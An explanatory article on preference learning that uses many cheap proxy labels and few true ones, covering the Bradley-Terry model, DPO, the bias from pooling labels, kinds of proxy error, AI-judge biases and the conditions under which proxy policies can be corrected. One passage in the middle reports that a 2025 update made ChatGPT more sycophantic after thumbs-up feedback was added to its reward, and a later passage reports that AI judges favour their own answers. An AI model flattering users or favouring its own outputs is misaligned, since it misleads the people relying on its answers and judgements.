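# When proxy preference labels can be corrected toward true preferences, and when they cannot

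## Learning from many proxy labels and few true ones

Preference learning trains an AI model on comparisons. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developer then adjusts the model to make responses like the winner more probable. Most large language models go through a stage of this kind. The developer usually wants the model to follow the judgement of particular people, such as specialists in a field, or to meet a particular standard, such as medical safety. Comparisons made by those people or according to that standard are the true labels. They are expensive, so developers often fill most of a dataset with proxy labels, which come from a cheaper source that may differ systematically from the true one.

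Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* that medicine, education and law are typical settings, because they often have a little expert data and a lot of proxy data. In their medical example, an experienced doctor supplies a few judgements and student doctors supply many. Two patients in their twenties, both postgraduates, describe a morning headache in different words. A student doctor blames stress and prescribes painkillers. The experienced doctor knows that a headache after lying down can be a sign of a tumour, and orders a blood test. A third patient, a 40-year-old teacher with fever, nausea and back pain, also gets different advice from the two doctors.

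However, the students and the experienced doctor both treat the first two patients as the same case and the third as a different one. The students' many judgements therefore contain good information about which patients are alike, but bad information about how to treat them. A developer would like to keep the information about which patients are alike and use the few judgements the doctor has time to give to correct the treatments.

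### Where proxy labels come from

Crowd workers are the most familiar source of proxy labels. In MultiPref, a public dataset, two crowd workers and two screened experts judged every pair of responses. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs (a tie counts as a verdict) and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha treats the 9.2% as a lower bound because pairs on which each group agrees internally are likely to be the easy ones.

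Chatbot users supply free labels whenever they press a thumbs-up button or choose between two responses. AI models can also label responses. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a weak model learns from a small set of human-labelled pairs, for instance 34,000 pairs or a fifth of a public Anthropic dataset, and then labels the rest to train a stronger model. An AI judge's labels may reflect the leanings of one group of humans. All three judges that Jha tested agreed more often with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. If a developer wants expert judgement, validating an AI judge against crowd workers only compares one proxy with another.

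Expert labels can also be proxies, if the standard is something other than the experts' preferences. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 blinded comparisons by at least 736 clinicians, who also scored the responses for accuracy and harmlessness. The model that clinicians preferred most, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, received a failing harmlessness score in 18.0% of ratings, while Meta's Llama 3.3, which came second from last in preference, failed in 6.8%. These rates are only loosely comparable because the models did not all face the same mix of cases. Stronger evidence comes from comparing responses within each pair, where length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than their own ratings of accuracy and harm did. The clinicians' choices are therefore true labels if the aim is a model that clinicians like, but proxy labels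 if the aim is a safe one.

### From comparisons to a policy

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, the response $y_w$ that the rater chose and the response $y_l$ that the rater turned down. Most methods assume that a reward lies behind the choice: a number $r(x,y)$ for how good response $y$ is as an answer to $x$. Raters are noisy, so the better response wins often rather than always, and it wins more reliably the larger the gap in reward. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, makes this exact:

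$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. When two responses have equal reward, each wins half the time. The better response wins 73% of the time if the gap in reward is 1, and 88% if it is 2. Since only the gap enters the formula, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so the absolute level of reward cannot be determined from comparisons. To fit a reward model, the developer looks for the $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$.

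The next step is to turn the reward into behaviour. A policy $\pi$ is a model seen as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses, with $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability of response $y$. Training begins from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before preference training, and seeks the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

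averaged over prompts. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses that the new policy produces. It is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as they part, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the price of parting. Developers include the penalty partly because a reward model is only trustworthy on responses similar to the ones it learned from.

This problem has an exact solution:

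$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}$$

The policy $\pi_r$ gives each response a probability equal to its reference probability times the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, divided by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives this by showing that the objective for each prompt equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the unique best policy.

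Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The sum $Z(x)$ is hard to compute for a language model, which has an astronomical number of possible responses. It is the same for every response to a given prompt, however, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains of the reward is a score that needs only the probabilities under the two policies, $s_\pi(x,y) = \beta\,[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$. Putting this score in place of the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

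$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\pi(x,y_w) - s_\pi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

A developer can minimise this directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The same algebra means that every policy implies a reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a constant for each prompt. The true policy is optimal for the true reward and the proxy policy is optimal for the proxy reward, with the same penalty for moving away from the same reference policy, so a disagreement between two groups of raters can be expressed as a difference between those two policies.

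### What happens when the developer pools the labels

Suppose one prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The proxy raters swap the top two, giving rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Let the reference policy be uniform and let $\beta = 1$. For the true policy, the exponentials of the rewards are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The proxy policy has the same probabilities with the first two swapped. As a check on the algebra, the rewards implied by the true policy are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31. Each is 1.31 lower than the original, so the gaps between them are unchanged.

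Now suppose that the developer holds 9,000 proxy comparisons of A with B and 1,000 true ones, and trains on all 10,000 without marking which is which. The true raters choose A with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$. The proxy raters choose it with probability $\sigma(-1) = 0.269$. In the pool, the expected rate for A is

$$0.9 \times 0.269 + 0.1 \times 0.731 \approx 0.315$$

The fitted model will reproduce this figure. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss amounts to bringing the model's preference rates as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the rates in the data, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs. With a single pair, the rates match exactly. The pooled reward therefore follows the larger dataset and puts A below B by 0.78, when A is truly ahead by 1.

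Collecting more labels in the same proportions makes the pooled estimate more precise but doesn't reduce its bias. The 1,000 true labels alone would estimate the true rate of 0.731 with a standard error of about 0.014. Pooling cuts the standard error to about 0.004 but shifts the estimate by 0.416, about thirty times the original standard error. Giving the true labels extra weight reduces this bias but can't remove it. If each true label counts nine times, A and B tie. Heavier weights put A ahead, but the estimate reaches 0.731 only if the proxy labels are ignored altogether.

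The table extends the example to comparisons of all three pairs, in equal numbers and with the same nine-to-one mixture. The last column is the average true reward of each policy's responses.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Proxy | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 1.15 |
| Pooled | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 1.19 |
| True | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.58 |

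Because the proxy raters are right about C, the proxy policy does beat the reference policy. Zhu and colleagues describe proxy data as having one part that moves a model towards the true policy and another that moves it away. Pooling the proxy and true labels keeps both parts, so the developer pays the expert rate for a tenth of the data but does barely better than with no true labels (1.19 against 1.15).

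With more than one pair, the pooled rates can also be inconsistent with each other. The rates for A against C and B against C imply that A is behind B by 0.787, while the direct comparison gives 0.776. No single reward function fits all three, even though each group of raters follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The discrepancy is tiny here, but pooling can cause larger errors. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that when raters differ and the labels are anonymous, the fit converges to something like a Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others. This ranking can differ from the ranking by the raters' average reward, however much data there is. If 60% of labels come from raters for whom B is ahead by 2, and 40% from raters for whom A is ahead by 4, the average reward favours A by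 0.4, yet B wins about 54% of the comparisons. So pooling is a poor choice even for a developer who would be content with a compromise between the two groups.

OpenAI ran into a related problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, a plentiful proxy, to a main reward signal that the company trusted more. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes in the update together weakened the influence of the main signal, which had kept sycophancy down, and user feedback can favour agreeable responses. Because the update included other changes, the thumbs data may be only part of the cause. The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

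### What would make the proxy labels worth having

For the single pair above, a developer would be right to discard the proxy labels, since 1,000 true labels are enough to show whether A or B is preferred. But real datasets contain many thousands of prompts, and 1,000 true labels spread over 1,000 prompts leave only one for each. A single comparison of A with B picks the wrong winner 27% of the time, and most prompts that users will send are not in the dataset. The model therefore has to learn something from the true labels that carries over from one prompt to another, and there may be too few true labels for that without the proxy labels.

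There is also good evidence that proxy labels can help a great deal when developers check them before training on them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, built reward models from a small set of human-verified pairs and a pool of 40 million others. In an early version, adding 12 million unchecked pairs from the pool did not improve on the starting model. In a smaller test, filtering new pairs with AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with human annotators raised it by 2.3. The AI judges became more useful when the researchers showed them similar human-labelled examples before each decision. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 26 million pairs, most of which had passed only automatic checks built on the human labels, averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison, almost nine times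 its size, averaged 73.8.

The example of the doctors suggests why this might be possible. If the student doctors make the same mistake with every patient who has a morning headache, a few corrections from the experienced doctor can fix all of those cases, including patients the experienced doctor never saw, because the students' labels already group these patients together. If the students' mistakes follow no pattern, or if they cannot tell a morning headache from any other kind, correcting the label for one patient helps little with the next, and the developer needs a true label for every case.

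Some true labels are necessary, since even unlimited proxy data leads at best to the proxy policy. Statisticians call the number of labels needed to reach a given error with a given probability the sample complexity of a learning problem. A developer with a large, cheap set of proxy labels and a small, expensive set of true ones needs to know what the two must have in common for the proxy labels to reduce the number of true labels needed, and by how much.

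## Work out how the proxy labels differ from the true ones

Suppose the proxy raters choose response A over response B 62% of the time. How often the true raters would choose A depends on why the two groups differ. If the proxy raters have the same preferences as the true raters but record the wrong choice one time in five, the true rate is 70%. If they prefer the same responses but only a fifth as strongly, it is 92%. If they favour long answers and A is much longer than B, it could be 27%. A developer therefore has to find out how the two groups differ before correcting the labels.

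The table lists six kinds of difference between proxy and true labels. In it, $p$ is the rate at which the true raters choose one response over another, and $q$ is the proxy raters' rate for the same pair. The true reward is $r$ and the proxy reward is $\tilde r$.

| Difference | Formula | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | $q = (1-2e)\,p + e$ | Subtract $e$ from $q$, then divide by $1-2e$ |
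| Change of scale | $\tilde r = r/T$ | Multiply the proxy reward by $T$ |
| Bias on a feature $f$ | $\tilde r = r + b\,f(y)$ | Estimate $b$ and subtract the extra term |
| Right groups, wrong answers | $r = h(g(x),y)$, $\;\tilde r = \tilde h(g(x),y)$ | Relearn the answer for each group $g(x)$ from true labels |
| Missed distinction | $\tilde r(x_1,y) = \tilde r(x_2,y)$ but $r(x_1,y) \neq r(x_2,y)$ | Buy true labels for the cases that the proxy raters merge |
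| Different values | $r = \sum_k w_k f_k$, $\;\tilde r = \sum_k v_k f_k$ | Refit the weights on true labels |

### Random flips and changes of scale

A rater who flips labels at random records the opposite of the intended choice with probability $e$, whatever the pair. A vote for A can then come about in two ways. Either the rater favours A and records it correctly, which has probability $p(1-e)$, or the rater favours B and slips, which has probability $(1-p)e$. The two add up to $(1-2e)p + e$, and solving for $p$ gives

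$$p = \frac{q - e}{1 - 2e}$$

With $e = 0.2$ and an observed rate of 0.62, the true rate is $(0.62 - 0.2)/(1 - 0.4) = 0.70$. As long as $e$ is below one half, flips move every rate towards 50% but never past it, so the better response is still preferred more often, and enough labels will recover the true rate. Dividing by $1-2e$ also magnifies the sampling error, so in this example it takes about three proxy labels to match the precision of one true label. To correct for flips during training, the developer replaces $\sigma(\Delta)$ in the Bradley-Terry loss with $(1-2e)\,\sigma(\Delta) + e$, where $\Delta$ is the model's reward gap between the two responses.

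A change of scale keeps the order of the responses but makes the choices noisier. Suppose the proxy divides true reward gaps by $T = 5$. An observed rate of 62% corresponds to a proxy gap of 0.49, so the true gap is 2.45 and the true rate is 92%. The developer can either multiply the proxy rewards by $T$ or divide the penalty $\beta$ by $T$, because only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ enters the formula for the optimal policy. The developer can't estimate $T$ from proxy labels alone, but because it is a single number, estimating it takes relatively few true labels. A logistic regression of the true labels on the proxy reward gap has $T$ as its slope, and with well-measured proxy gaps of 0.4, 400 true labels would estimate a $T$ of 5 with a standard error of about 0.4.

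On a single pair, flips and a change of scale look the same. You can tell them apart by looking at pairs where the true raters are almost unanimous. Proxy raters with $e = 0.2$ still get 20% of these wrong. Proxy raters with $T = 5$ get 12% wrong when the true gap is 10 and only 2% when it is 20.

### Biases, groups and values

Length is the standard example of a feature bias. Suppose that every extra 100 words adds 0.5 to the proxy reward and nothing to the true one, and that A is 300 words longer than B. The bias then adds 1.5 to the proxy gap in A's favour. Subtracting this from the observed gap of 0.49 leaves a true gap of −1.01, so the true raters favour B and choose A only 27% of the time.

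A developer can't measure this bias by checking whether the winners tend to be longer, since a longer answer is sometimes better. Fronset's *Judge Length Bias Flips Direction Between Similar Tasks* reports that, in a commercial benchmark, AI judges picked the shorter answers in 17 of 22 content tasks and the longer ones in the other 5. The winners were longer for short promotional posts but shorter for promotional messages on X. Some of this may reflect real quality, since a summary that leaves things out is worse. These results are still a good reason to estimate $b$ against true labels, separately for each type of task. Human raters need the same check, because length also helped to predict the clinicians' choices in the data that Elhassan and colleagues analysed.

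The student doctors in the earlier example identify the right groups but give the wrong answers for them. An adapter, a small function that the developer fits on the true labels, can correct the answer for each group.

If the students couldn't tell a morning headache from an ordinary one, the proxy reward would be identical for both kinds of patient, and any correction based only on that reward would treat them the same. The developer would then need true labels for both kinds of patient, and a correction that takes the patient's description as input.

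Raters with different values notice the same qualities but weigh them differently. One group might care mostly about accuracy and another about warmth. Mathematically, a length bias is a special case in which the true weight on length is zero, and the same regression corrects both if the developer has measured the relevant qualities. Telling raters to ignore length might fix a careless habit, but people who care more about warmth than accuracy haven't made a mistake, and they will probably label the same way next time.

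### Why the agreement rate is not enough

Developers often summarise a proxy by how often its labels match the true ones. This number is a poor guide to whether the proxy is repairable. Take the pair with a true gap of 2 and proxy raters with $T = 5$. A true rater chooses the better response with probability 0.881 and a proxy rater with probability 0.599, so the chance that two single labels agree is

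$$0.881 \times 0.599 + 0.119 \times 0.401 \approx 0.575$$

This agreement rate is barely above chance, but multiplying the proxy reward by 5 corrects it completely. Even two true labels for this pair would agree only 79% of the time.

Suppose two AI judges each match the experts' settled verdict on 80% of prompts. The first makes random mistakes on all topics, while the second is wrong only about drug interactions, which make up a fifth of the prompts, and there it always picks the worse answer. If the first judge's mistakes are independent, a majority vote over five of its labels per prompt raises its accuracy to 94%. Repeating the second judge's labels doesn't help at all, and a model that learns from them will give bad advice about drug interactions. But once the developer finds the pattern, reversing that judge's labels on drug interactions makes them all correct. The two judges need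 different corrections even though their agreement rates are the same.

### Label one sample with both sources

To find out which differences are present, the developer needs pairs that both the proxy raters and the true raters have labelled. The pairs should be drawn at random from the prompts and responses the developer cares about, because choosing pairs on which the proxy raters were confident would hide many of their errors. Neither group should know the other's verdicts. An AI judge should compare each pair in both orders, because many judges are biased towards the answer in the first position or the second. The developer can also use this random sample later for residual correction, which adjusts an estimate from many proxy labels by the average difference between the true and proxy labels in the sample.

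With 400 pairs and an agreement rate of 80%, the standard error on the overall rate is 2 percentage points. But a topic that makes up 5% of prompts will have only 20 pairs and a standard error of about 9 points. If mistakes on a small topic would be especially harmful, the developer should label extra pairs from it and give that topic's pairs proportionally less weight when computing overall figures.

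Some pairs should get a second true label, from another expert or from the same one some weeks later, to show how consistent the true raters are. If they choose A with probability $p$, two independent labels agree with probability $c = p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Solving this for the larger of $p$ and $1-p$ gives the rate at which a perfect judge, one that always returned the experts' majority verdict, would match a single expert label:

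$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{2c - 1}}{2}$$

If two experts agree with each other 68% of the time, a proxy can match an expert's labels at most 80% of the time. That limit is exactly 80% when all pairs are equally hard and can be lower otherwise. A proxy that matches 75% of the experts' labels may therefore have little room for improvement, and it already matches the experts more often than they match each other.

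Sometimes the repeat labels will show that labelers hardly share a standard to approximate. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals, with four researchers to each proposal. When they worked alone, their preferences matched those of colleagues who had scored the same proposals only 53% of the time. Pairs then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. When researchers reported strong confidence in a revised preference, it matched the other pair's 68% of the time.

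Baig and colleagues also used transcripts of these conversations to classify the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Conversation can resolve both. In 23% the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. These disagreements look much more like missed distinctions and different values than random flips, and they occurred among experts whom a developer might have treated as a single source of true labels.

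Discussion is a good way to improve true labels. Filtering a pilot sample by confidence is riskier because it keeps the easy pairs, and the proxy's error rates on those won't hold for the rest. A developer can train on just the confident labels but should measure the proxy's errors on the whole sample.

The next step is to break disagreement down by topic, difference in length, order, formatting, and which model wrote each response. With enough categories, some will look bad by chance. Among 40 categories with no real effect, about two will cross the usual 5% threshold for significance. It is safer to look for patterns in half of the sample and test them on the other half.

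The developer can then fit several of the candidate errors at once:

$$\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1)} = a_t\,\Delta \tilde r \;-\; c_L\,\Delta L$$

The left side is the odds that a true rater prefers the first response. On the right side, $\Delta\tilde r$ is the gap in proxy reward, $\Delta L$ is the gap in length, and $a_t$ is the slope for topic $t$. If every slope is near 1 and $c_L$ is near zero, the proxy needs no correction of these kinds. A slope of 5 in every topic suggests a change of scale, and a clearly positive $c_L$ suggests a bias towards length. A negative slope in one topic means that the proxy raters tend to reverse the true preferences there. A slope near zero means that their labels are nearly useless for that topic, perhaps because the raters miss a distinction, and the developer will have to rely on true labels. Noise in the proxy gaps also pulls the slopes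 towards zero, so the gaps should come from a reward model trained on plenty of proxy labels.

Random flips need their own term, $e$, which the developer can estimate from the proxy's error rate on pairs where the experts are nearly unanimous. If two forms of error fit about equally well, the better choice is the one that more accurately predicts true labels outside the fitting sample.

### How AI judges differ from people

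TASTE was designed mainly to test whether AI models could stand in for the researchers. Its benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had, with strong confidence, scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores implied the same preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the weakest matched about 41%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually match between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. The uncertainty is larger than that range suggests, because the pairs draw on only 50 proposals.

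Two biases explain part of the shortfall. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though their instructions included the researchers' rubric, which warned against this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. That is only about three pairs, but a developer might test a suspected bias the same way, by removing the cue and checking whether agreement improves.

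Newer models did not necessarily score better. Every model except Fable 5 scored within two standard deviations of chance, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, two of the latest models tested.

A lack of research ability is an unlikely explanation. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models and 24 human experts designed series of experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best expert attempts, with an efficiency equivalent to having 2.3 times as much computing power (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Designing good experiments is evidently a different skill from predicting which proposals a group of researchers will like. *TASTE* measures agreement with the researchers, not how the projects would turn out, so some of the models' choices may even have been better than the researchers'. A commenter on the LessWrong version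 of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either they or the models had given a considered opinion. For a developer who wants those researchers' considered preferences, this is a problem with the true labels as well as the proxy.

Larger models aren't reliably closer to human judgement on ordinary tasks either. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges on a test set with human labels. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, agreed with the human labels 64.8% of the time, while Qwen3-8B, with about 8 billion, agreed 70.1% of the time. Training on judging examples, including some that varied the order, length and formatting of the answers, raised a related 8-billion-parameter model's agreement from 69.6% to 76.8%.

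Some biases may grow as models improve. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability does not reduce a judge's preference for its own answers and can increase it. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They found that judges' preference for longer answers had weakened, while their preference for their own answers had strengthened. A length correction from two years ago may be too strong for a current judge, so the developer should repeat the pilot whenever the judge changes. The developer would also be wise to separately check pairs in which the judge's own model wrote one of the responses.

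A judge's accuracy can vary greatly between types of prompt. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark with an easy part and an adversarial part in which the answer that looks better on the surface is the worse one. The median judge agreed with the human labels on 89% of the easy pairs. Average agreement on the adversarial pairs was 45.6%, worse than chance, even after averaging over both answer orders. Validating a judge only on the easy pairs would not have revealed this problem.

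Mukherjee and Sitaram then tested whether the judges represented the distinction internally even though their verdicts didn't reflect it. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the human label from the numbers inside each judge as it processed a pair. The probes were right 84.6% of the time. Much of this accuracy could come from answer length, since always choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time on this benchmark. But after the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels. So the judges represented something about quality that their verdicts left out, which makes this a bias that true labels can correct.

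On MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chatbot conversations, the probes matched 75.6% of the human labels, while the consistency formula above allows up to about 77%. Humans matched each other only 64.6% of the time. The gains were largest on benchmarks where length predicted the human label well. On two of the eight benchmarks, the probes did no better than the judge's own verdict averaged over both answer orders, so a developer should try that simpler fix first. Probes also require access to a model's internal activations, which rules out most judges that developers can only reach through a company's interface.

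## Check whether both groups of raters tell the same cases apart

A probe can recover a distinction that a judge's verdict leaves out only because the judge's activations still contain it. Similarly, if the proxy policy gives two prompts the same distribution over responses, any method that adjusts the policy's output will also give them the same distribution, so the method works only if both prompts should get the same one.

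Zhu and colleagues turned this idea into a set of conditions. When the conditions hold, a fairly simple function converts the proxy policy into the true one, and the developer can learn that function from fewer true labels than learning the true policy from scratch would take. Their December 2024 preprint has four conditions. The poster for the version they presented at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, replaces two of them with a single inequality that covers more cases.

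### The four conditions

Let $\pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid x)$ be the true policy's distribution over responses to prompt $x$, and $\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ the proxy policy's. The preprint starts with shared level sets. A level set is a group of prompts to which a policy gives the same response distribution, and two policies share level sets if, for every pair of prompts,

$$\pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid x_1) = \pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid x_2) \iff \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid x_1) = \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid x_2)$$

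In the medical example, the experienced doctor and the students must sort patients into the same groups, even if they prescribe different treatments. Both should put "I have a morning headache" and "I have a headache as I wake up" in the same group. Zhu and colleagues think this is reasonable to expect of student doctors but not of crowd workers with no medical background, because understanding a patient's description is part of basic medical training.

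Image inclusion concerns the advice itself. Write $\mathcal X$ for the set of all prompts and $\pi^\dagger(\mathcal X)$ for the set of response distributions that the true policy uses for at least one of them. The condition is

$$\pi^\dagger(\mathcal X) \subseteq \tilde\pi(\mathcal X)$$

For each kind of patient, the students must give the experienced doctor's mix of advice to some kind of patient, though not necessarily the same kind. For example, if the doctor orders a blood test for one kind of patient 90% of the time and rest the other 10%, there must be some kind of patient for whom the students order blood tests and rest in those same proportions. This is much stricter than requiring the students to order blood tests sometimes, which is a condition on support.

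The next condition makes the problem small enough to learn. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of up to 100 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses, and a distribution must give each one a probability. Zhu and colleagues assume that a short list of $D$ numbers is enough to identify any distribution the proxy policy uses. Formally, there is a one-to-one function $\phi$ from a bounded region $V$ of $D$-dimensional space to response distributions, and its outputs include all of $\tilde\pi(\mathcal X)$. Nearby points in $V$ must give similar distributions, and vice versa. For the doctors, the $D$ numbers might stand for the few facts about a patient that determine the advice. The assumption is more plausible for medical questions than for questions in general, since sensible medical advice is a tiny part of all possible text.

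The last condition in the preprint concerns the function $F$ that takes each proxy distribution to the true distribution for the same prompts. It must be Lipschitz continuous, which means that some constant $L$ satisfies

$$d\big(F(p), F(q)\big) \le L\, d(p,q), \qquad d(p,q) = \beta \max_y \left|\log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right|$$

for all proxy distributions $p$ and $q$. If the students advise two patients almost identically, the experienced doctor can't advise them very differently. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a student who prescribes a dose close to the expert's, or who changes the dose by a similar amount when a patient improves.

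They don't expect the condition to hold for crowd workers or adversarial raters. That seems too pessimistic about consistent adversaries. If the proxy raters' rewards are the true rewards with the sign reversed, and the reference policy is uniform, $F$ replaces each probability with its reciprocal and rescales the results to sum to one, and its $L$ is at most 2. Adversaries whose choices follow no stable rule cause more trouble.

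In place of shared level sets and the Lipschitz condition on $F$, the poster by Zhu and colleagues has a single inequality on pairs of prompts:

$$d\big(\pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid x_1),\, \pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid x_2)\big) \;\le\; L\; d\big(\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid x_1),\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid x_2)\big)$$

If the proxy policy gives two prompts the same distribution, the right side of the inequality is zero. The left side must then be zero, so the true policy gives the two prompts the same distribution too. The preprint required the converse, but this inequality does not.

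### Why the converse is unnecessary

There is a function $F$ such that $\pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid x) = F(\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid x))$ for every prompt $x$ exactly when any two prompts with the same response distribution under the proxy policy also have the same response distribution under the true policy.

To see that this is necessary, suppose that $F$ exists and that $\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid x_1) = \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid x_2)$. A function gives equal outputs for equal inputs, so

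$$\pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid x_1) = F(\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid x_1)) = F(\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid x_2)) = \pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid x_2)$$

To see that the condition is sufficient, define $F(p)$ as $\pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid x)$ for each distribution $p$ that the proxy policy uses, where $x$ is any prompt that receives $p$. By assumption, all prompts with the same proxy distribution have the same $\pi^\dagger$, so the definition doesn't depend on which prompt we choose.

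The proof does not use the converse. If the true policy treats two prompts alike and the proxy policy does not, $F$ maps two different inputs to the same output.

This matters in practice because proxies often make distinctions that they shouldn't. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test of a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family on pairs of prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. Identical responses scored about 0.24 higher on average under the white and male prompts. This would be harmless if every response to a prompt shifted equally, but the shifts were unequal. When the prompt changed from black to white, the reward rose by 0.331 for responses that a model had written for the white prompts, but by only 0.153 for responses written for the black prompts. Changing the race in the prompt moves the reward gap between the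 two kinds of response by about 0.18, so a policy trained on this reward would learn to answer black and white users differently.

If the true standard is to answer both kinds of prompt in the same way, this proxy violates the preprint's condition of shared level sets but can still satisfy the poster's inequality. An adapter can map both proxy distributions to the same true one. Training it may require true labels from both kinds of prompt, so the needless distinction can increase the number of labels the developer needs, but the correction is still possible.

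### What a missed distinction costs

Now suppose that the students can't tell morning headaches from ordinary ones and give both kinds of patient the same advice. The experienced doctor orders a test with probability 0.9 for a morning headache and 0.1 for an ordinary one, and otherwise prescribes painkillers. An adapter that sees only the students' distribution has to choose one probability for everybody. If the two kinds of patient are equally common, the choice that brings it closest to the true policy, in average KL divergence, is 0.5. The remaining divergence is

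$$0.9 \log\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

nats per case (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). The sum is the same for both kinds of patient. More true labels will estimate the 0.5 more precisely, but the loss stays at 0.37 however many the developer buys. Training on comparisons gives the same result. Under a uniform reference policy, which already orders the test half the time, the adapter leaves these patients exactly where they were before training.

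The loss is easier to overlook when one kind of patient is rare. If morning headaches make up 5% of cases, the best single probability is 0.14, the weighted average of 0.9 and 0.1. The average loss falls to 0.08 nats, but for patients with morning headaches it is 1.46 nats, and they get the test 14% of the time instead of 90%.

Exact ties like this hardly ever occur in a language model, because changing one word of a prompt slightly changes the probability of some response. If neither policy ever gives two prompts exactly the same distribution, every prompt is alone in its level set, so the two policies trivially share level sets. A function $F$ then exists even if the students are very bad at recognising morning headaches, but their poor recognition makes $L$ large. Suppose the students order the test with probability 0.52 for morning headaches and 0.50 for ordinary ones. With $\beta = 1$,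 the distance between the two proxy distributions is 0.041 and the distance between the true ones is 2.20, so $L$ must be at least 54.

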